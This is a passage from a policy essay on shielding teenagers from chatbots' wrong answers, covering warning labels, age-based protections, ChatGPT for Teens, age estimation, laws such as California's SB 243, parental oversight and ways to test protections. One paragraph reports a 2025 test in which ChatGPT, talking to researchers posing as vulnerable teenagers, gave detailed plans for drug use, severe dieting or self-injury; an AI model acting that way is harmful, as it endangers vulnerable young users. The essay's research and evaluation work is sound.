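| Short text about limits | General knowledge of errors | Puppart and Aru: no reliable fall in over-reliance | 18–19 | Students reject more right answers |
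| Workshop with practice | Signs of a vague question or poor answer | Clerc and colleagues: fewer vague questions accepted, more follow-ups | 13–15 | Pupils may blame their own questions for a chatbot's errors |
| AI label | Who or what produced the material | Chen and colleagues: more trust in bots, less in news | 15–18 | Readers doubt true material or trust unlabelled material |
| Disclaimer | A general reminder that errors happen | Greussing and colleagues: no significant effect; *To Rely or Not to Rely?*: better choices on one of two tasks | Adults | Readers ignore it or doubt every answer |
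| Source links | A way to check one answer | Kim, Vaughan and colleagues: less agreement with wrong answers, more with right ones | Adults | Readers take an unopened link as proof |
| Explanation | Reasons to examine | Kim, Vaughan and colleagues: more agreement with right and wrong answers | Adults | A fluent explanation makes an error more convincing |
| Expressed uncertainty | Doubt about one answer | Experiment described by Puppart: less over-reliance | Adults | Confident errors seem safer |
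| Answering first | The user's own answer, for comparison | Experiment described by Puppart: less over-reliance | Adults | Users cling to a wrong first guess |
| Reminder about accuracy | None; it directs attention to truth | Brown and Gummerum: no reliable effect with web pages | 11–20 | Unclear |
| Transparent style | A statement that the speaker is an AI without feelings | Kim, Xie and Yang: slightly lower trust, not tested with wrong answers | 11–15 | Teenagers find the chatbot less helpful and may stop using it |

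## Setting protections for different ages

Labels and lessons leave every decision to the teenager, but a service can also make some decisions for her by refusing to discuss a topic, alerting a parent or barring users her age. This requires a rough estimate of her age and a reason to treat a 12-year-old differently from a 16-year-old.

### Where to draw the lines

A good way to choose a protection is to identify a problem and then check whether it changes with age. Some problems lessen with age. Older participants were better at avoiding false statements in Brown and Gummerum's experiment, and they were less swayed by other people's ratings in Knoll and colleagues' study. But Brown and Gummerum compared only two broad age groups (11 to 16 and 16 to 20), and the decline Knoll and colleagues found was gradual, so neither study can justify a specific age cutoff.

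Services base their age limits mostly on law. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, which is why so many set their minimum age at 13. EU data protection law lets children consent for themselves at 16, but each country may lower that age to as low as 13. Legislators chose these ages to protect personal data, not because children can spot a chatbot's errors by then. Companies also interpret their responsibilities differently. In 2025, Anthropic required users of its chatbot Claude to be 18, while Google began offering its chatbot Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts.

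One reasonable scheme for three age groups would look like this.

| Protection | Problem it addresses | 9–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 | Basis for the age line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent sets up the account | Children give away personal information | Always | If both agree | If both agree | Legal convention |
| Prompt to check answers about health | Readers miss false statements | Check with an adult | Check a named source or a pharmacist | Same, but only for risky answers | Some evidence of gradual improvement |
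| No claims to have feelings | A friendly tone can raise trust in wrong answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No line needed |
| No romantic or companion characters | Attachment to software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Convention (18) |
| Parent sees topics | No adult knows what the child has read | Yes | Yes, and the teenager knows | Only if the teenager agrees | Judgement, untested |
| Alert to a parent when life is in danger | The child has told nobody | Yes | Yes, after human review | Yes, with a choice of another adult | Judgement, untested |

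Only the second row is based on evidence about age, and that evidence comes from web pages. Kim, Xie and Yang tested the relational style on 11- to 15-year-olds, and the closest experiment with wrong answers used adults. There is therefore no good reason to let a chatbot claim feelings to a 16-year-old but not to a 15-year-old.

The scheme loosens at 16 partly to give teenagers practice at judging less filtered answers before they turn 18. When OpenAI identifies a teenager's account as belonging to an adult, it turns off the teen protections and removes the parental controls, according to its *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. A teenager with little practice by then would start getting unfiltered answers all at once.

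A minimum age of 13 doesn't keep younger children away, as Mann's figures for 9-year-olds show. If a service closes a 10-year-old's account, she may just use her older brother's and get answers meant for someone his age.

### One version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it has extra safeguards on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence and dangerous activities, and it reminds users to take breaks. If a pupil seems to want a quick answer to her homework, it can steer her to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the solution. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

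These rules build on principles for under-18s that OpenAI added to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) reports that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, advises developers to be more protective of younger users and says that young people's experiences with AI should be "thoroughly supervised and discussed with trusted adults", so that they learn to question what chatbots tell them.

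OpenAI has followed this advice only in part. It separates minors from adults, but a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old start with the same defaults. Supervision is optional, because a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. A linked parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice or image features and make Study Mode the default, but can't read the teenager's conversations. Either of them can end the link, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

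A chatbot may not follow the rules its company writes for it. Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, recalls a 2025 test in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them about risky behaviour but then gave detailed plans for drug use, severe dieting or self-injury. That test came before the teen version, and OpenAI now publishes results from its own tests of how its models handle difficult cases involving under-18s. The areas it names are sensitive ones, such as self-harm and age-restricted goods, and none of them would cover a calm, polite but wrong answer about a cold remedy.

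Study Mode might improve calibration because it makes pupils think before they see an answer, and answering first reduced over-reliance in one experiment with adults. OpenAI reports "promising gains in student performance" from early evaluations of such tools, but pupils can get better marks without getting better at noticing when the chatbot is wrong.

### Companion characters

Two large companies have gone further and stopped minors from chatting with companion characters. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day at first, and less later. Minors still had access to other features, including one called Stories, as the Kentucky Attorney General notes in a complaint.

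In October 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced controls that would let parents block their teenagers' access to some or all of Meta's AI characters. In January 2026, before the controls were ready, Meta said it would suspend all teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. The suspension included users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. According to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, teenagers were still limited to the company's general assistant, Meta AI, in mid-2026.

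Removing teenagers' access to AI characters addresses attachment but not factual errors. A 14-year-old who can no longer confide in a boyfriend character on Instagram can still ask Meta AI about paracetamol and may get a wrong answer. The age limit of 18 is a convention, since no study has shown that AI companions harm 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds.

Character.AI's later bankruptcy is a warning about confiding in any company's software. The company filed in October 2026 and put its business up for sale. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale. They claimed that the data on offer included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that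 the opening bid of $10 million put no privacy limits on the buyer.

The company's statement of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names the same bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, as the winner with a bid of over $32 million. The buyer plans to keep the service running. The sale will include adults' chat histories but not under-18s' accounts and data. It still needs approval from a court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

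### Estimating who is a minor

All these rules depend on age assurance, which is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. OpenAI had begun introducing age estimates for ChatGPT users by December 2025. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported that the rollout was continuing on 20 January 2026, with the EU due to follow within weeks. The estimates are based on signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult mistaken for a minor can send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rates.

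A hypothetical example shows why those rates matter. A service has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and its software catches 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The software wrongly flags only one adult in 20, but adults outnumber minors nine to one, so a third of the people it flags (45 of 135) are adults. On a homework service where half of the 1,000 users are minors, the same software would flag 450 minors and 25 adults, so only about one flagged user in 19 would be an adult.

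The 10 minors whom the software misses get the adult version. The service can catch more of them by flagging anyone who might be under 18. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would give people the teen version if it was unsure of their age. This approach only moves the cut-off, as a warning does when it makes a student suspicious of every answer. If the software gets no better at telling minors from adults, catching 98 of the 100 minors would mean flagging about 170 adults instead of 45. This estimate uses the same bell-curve method as d′.

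An adult wrongly flagged as a teen loses little if the teen version still answers her questions. She loses more if she needs frank information about an eating disorder, or if she has to show her face to get it. A service can therefore justify more false flags when its protections are milder.

Three age groups are much harder to separate than two. Suppose software estimates age with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of two years. A teenager aged fourteen and a half is in the middle of the 13-to-15 group, but the software would put her in that group only about 55 per cent of the time. For someone who turns 16 next week, the chance would be lower still. A service that wants different rules at 13 and 16 should therefore rely on ages that parents or teenagers provide, and use estimates mainly to find users who say they are adults but seem to be children.

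Character.AI has promised to leave under-18s' data out of the sale, but it can only leave out accounts that it knows belong to minors. If the 2.1 million accounts were 90 per cent of all minors' accounts, the buyer would receive the chats of about 230,000 minors who had passed as adults.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is a law specifically for companion chatbots. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the law's main duties. Operators must make clear that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must publish their procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

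An operator that knows a user is a minor must also tell the user that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that the reminder must suggest a break. Operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027, and people injured by a violation can sue, according to the California Legislature's text of the bill.

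Three hours is a legislative choice with no evident basis in research on adolescents, and it would be too late for many important conversations. A girl who asks about two medicines may have swallowed them within five minutes. The word "knows" is also a problem, because a company that never tries to find out users' ages may owe minors less than one that does. Courts may have to decide whether an estimate of a user's age counts as knowledge.

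Like California's law, New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to respond to suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that the companion is not human, but New York's requirements cover users of every age. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders did not set new rules.

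Elsewhere, governments have mostly fitted chatbots into broader laws. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. The UK's Online Safety Act has required the services it covers to protect children from harmful material since July 2025, but it was not written for chatbots. Initially, whether it covered a particular chatbot depended on features such as web search or sharing between users. In September 2025, Australia's regulator registered industry codes requiring age checks from March 2026 for companion chatbots capable of producing sexual or self-harm content. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring a guardian's consent before a minor uses AI for emotional companionship.

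These laws mainly address harmful content, attachment, and deception about who is speaking. None of the duties described here requires a company to measure how often teenagers accept its chatbot's wrong answers.

### Parents, privacy and teenagers who tell nobody

Parents have a good claim to know something about what their children ask an AI. A 10-year-old may not realise that an answer is dangerous, or that she should ask someone else. Her mother may know about an allergy the girl forgot to mention, but she can't correct a wrong answer about a cold remedy if she never hears about it.

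McBain and colleagues found that most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody, and some probably choose a chatbot for that reason. In *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026), Moore, Kelly and Dvir, three clinicians who work with adolescents, imagine a girl who can't sleep at 2 a.m. because of trouble with a friend. She types her worries into a chatbot and is calm within 20 minutes. She might have stayed awake alone if she had expected her mother to find out, and another girl's trouble might be with her mother.

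As a compromise, Meta lets parents who supervise a teenager's account see up to 10 topics from the past seven days, but not the messages. The teenager can see the same list. Meta extended this to its separate Meta AI app in October 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). But the topics are very broad. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health and substance use, so a mother who sees it can't tell whether her daughter asked about paracetamol, panic attacks or cannabis. The list is too vague to help her correct a mistake, yet it may be enough to stop her daughter asking. This trade-off seems poor for a 16-year-old, though it may be reasonable for an 11-year-old.

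The advice Meta gives with the list is more useful for calibration. One question it suggests parents ask is "Has AI ever told you something that turned out to be wrong?" If a teenager has never caught the chatbot making something up, Meta suggests that the parent ask how the teenager would know if it had. A parent can ask both questions without seeing any topics.

Alerts about danger are easier to defend because a life may depend on them. At OpenAI, trained staff review signs of serious self-harm before the company alerts a linked parent, and in August 2026 it announced alerts about eating disorders too. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reports that Meta announced similar alerts in July for chats that suggest a risk of suicide. However, OpenAI's alerts reach only parents whose teenagers have agreed to link accounts, and a boy who confides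 in nobody is probably among the least likely to agree. Compulsory linking would include him, but he could open a second account or switch to a service with no alerts.

OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these conflict. But its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers from AI until adulthood with asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet. It reports that nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. We would expect a company that profits from young users to argue for their access. The argument is still reasonable for homework, but the figure is little evidence of what a lonely 13-year-old gains from a chatbot at night.

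### What teenagers want

Adolescents themselves seem to want guidance that leaves the decision to them. In *From Efficiency to Meaning* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 23 Americans aged 14 to 17 took part in seven online workshops. They imagined that their mothers had coeliac disease, a condition in which eating gluten damages the gut, and later that they had similar symptoms themselves. They asked ChatGPT questions and designed AI tools to help, such as food scanners.

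The participants expected AI to explain the disease, offer several options for what to do next and leave the choice to them. Most would not fully trust it to diagnose them, but they trusted it enough for a first look at their symptoms. They disagreed about whether it should offer emotional support.

Many also wanted help starting a conversation with an adult. Sarah (a pseudonym), 15, hoped that AI could "help tell me what to say", because people under stress may not know how to begin. A few saw no use for AI here. Jenny, 17, thought they could simply tell their mother.

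This is encouraging, but the researchers had asked participants to draw how AI would support them when talking to a trusted adult, so the idea was not entirely their own. Lee and colleagues recruited from summer programmes on subjects such as healthcare careers and computer science, and parents had to consent. Coeliac disease is also fairly easy to discuss with family. Teenagers who have a secret, or nobody to tell, might want something quite different from AI.

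A Canadian project on AI in children's healthcare included 28 interviews and a survey of more than 300 people aged 10 to 17. According to MediaSmarts' *Youth Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric Healthcare*, the young participants wanted to know when AI was involved, to be able to refuse it, and to have medical staff make the final decisions. Those conditions suit a hospital, but a teenager using a chatbot at home has no doctor to check its answer.

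### Sending a teenager to a person

When a question is too serious for a chatbot, it usually protects teenagers by referring them to human help. Meta AI, for example, won't discuss suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and points them to other resources when appropriate. This avoids dangerous advice, but a girl who mentions for the first time that she doesn't want to eat may take the refusal to mean she has said something shameful.

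How a chatbot words a refusal may matter as much as the refusal itself. In Tech Policy Press, people who test AI models for harm to young users report that teenagers treat the tone of a refusal as a sign of whether a system is judgemental or worth confiding in. This report is based on the testers' experience rather than an experiment, but the claim would be easy to test.

A better referral would follow Sarah's suggestion and help the young person start the conversation. For the girl whose headaches began when she stopped sleeping, a chatbot could draft a message to her mother: "I've been getting headaches and not sleeping. Can we talk tonight?" If she doesn't want to tell her mother, it could suggest a school nurse or an aunt, and ask which would be easiest. A 10-year-old may need only one instruction, such as "Show this screen to an adult." If someone's life is in danger, the chatbot should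 give the emergency number first, whatever the user's age.

California's annual reports will include the number of crisis referrals, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but that number won't show whether the referrals work. It could rise because more users are in danger, because the software finds more of them, or because it interrupts people who are only upset about an exam. Asking the teenager a few days later whether they have spoken to anyone would be more informative.

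### Better judgement or less use

A protection can reduce the number of wrong answers teenagers accept just by leading them to ask fewer questions. Suppose three similar groups of teenagers use a chatbot that answers 90 per cent of health questions correctly. The first group has no new protection. In the second, parents can see the topics, and the teenagers ask half as many questions as the first group. The third group sees a prompt to check a source.

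| Group | Questions asked | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 200 | 12 of 20 | 162 of 180 |
| Parents see topics | 100 | 6 of 10 | 81 of 90 |
| Prompt to check a source | 200 | 6 of 20 | 162 of 180 |

Both protections halve the number of wrong answers teenagers accept. But teenagers whose parents can see the topics still accept 60 per cent of the wrong answers they get, so their judgement is no better, and they lose 81 right answers. The prompt lowers the over-reliance rate to 30 per cent without reducing the number of right answers.

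The 100 missing questions may or may not be a loss, depending on whom or what the teenagers asked instead. If they asked their parents, and the parents were right 80 per cent of the time, the teenagers still got most of the help and some families talked more. If they asked nobody, they got no help. They may also have asked a chatbot with no protections, which would look like a success in the first company's figures.

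A service could test a new protection by randomly choosing which accounts get it first. After several weeks, it would show both groups the same saved answers, some right and some harmlessly wrong, and correct the errors afterwards. People who had stopped using the chatbot should take the test too, because if the most trusting teenagers had left, the rest would appear to have learned something even if no one had. An independent researcher should ask in confidence who or what the teenagers had turned to instead, because few would tell the company or a parent that they had switched to a rival.

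The service would also have to analyse each age group separately. If each teenager judged one wrong answer, researchers would need about 385 teenagers in each comparison group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60 to 50 per cent. Two comparison groups at each of three ages would require about 2,300 teenagers, though fewer would be enough if each judged several answers. University researchers might struggle to recruit that many, but a company with millions of young users could do it easily.

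Some protections, such as emergency help for someone who is suicidal, are too important to withhold from a random half of users. A company can instead give everyone the help, randomly vary its wording, and compare how many teenagers go on to speak to a person after seeing each version. Topic reports, Study Mode and reminders to take a break are less critical, so a company can test them by withholding them from a random half of users.
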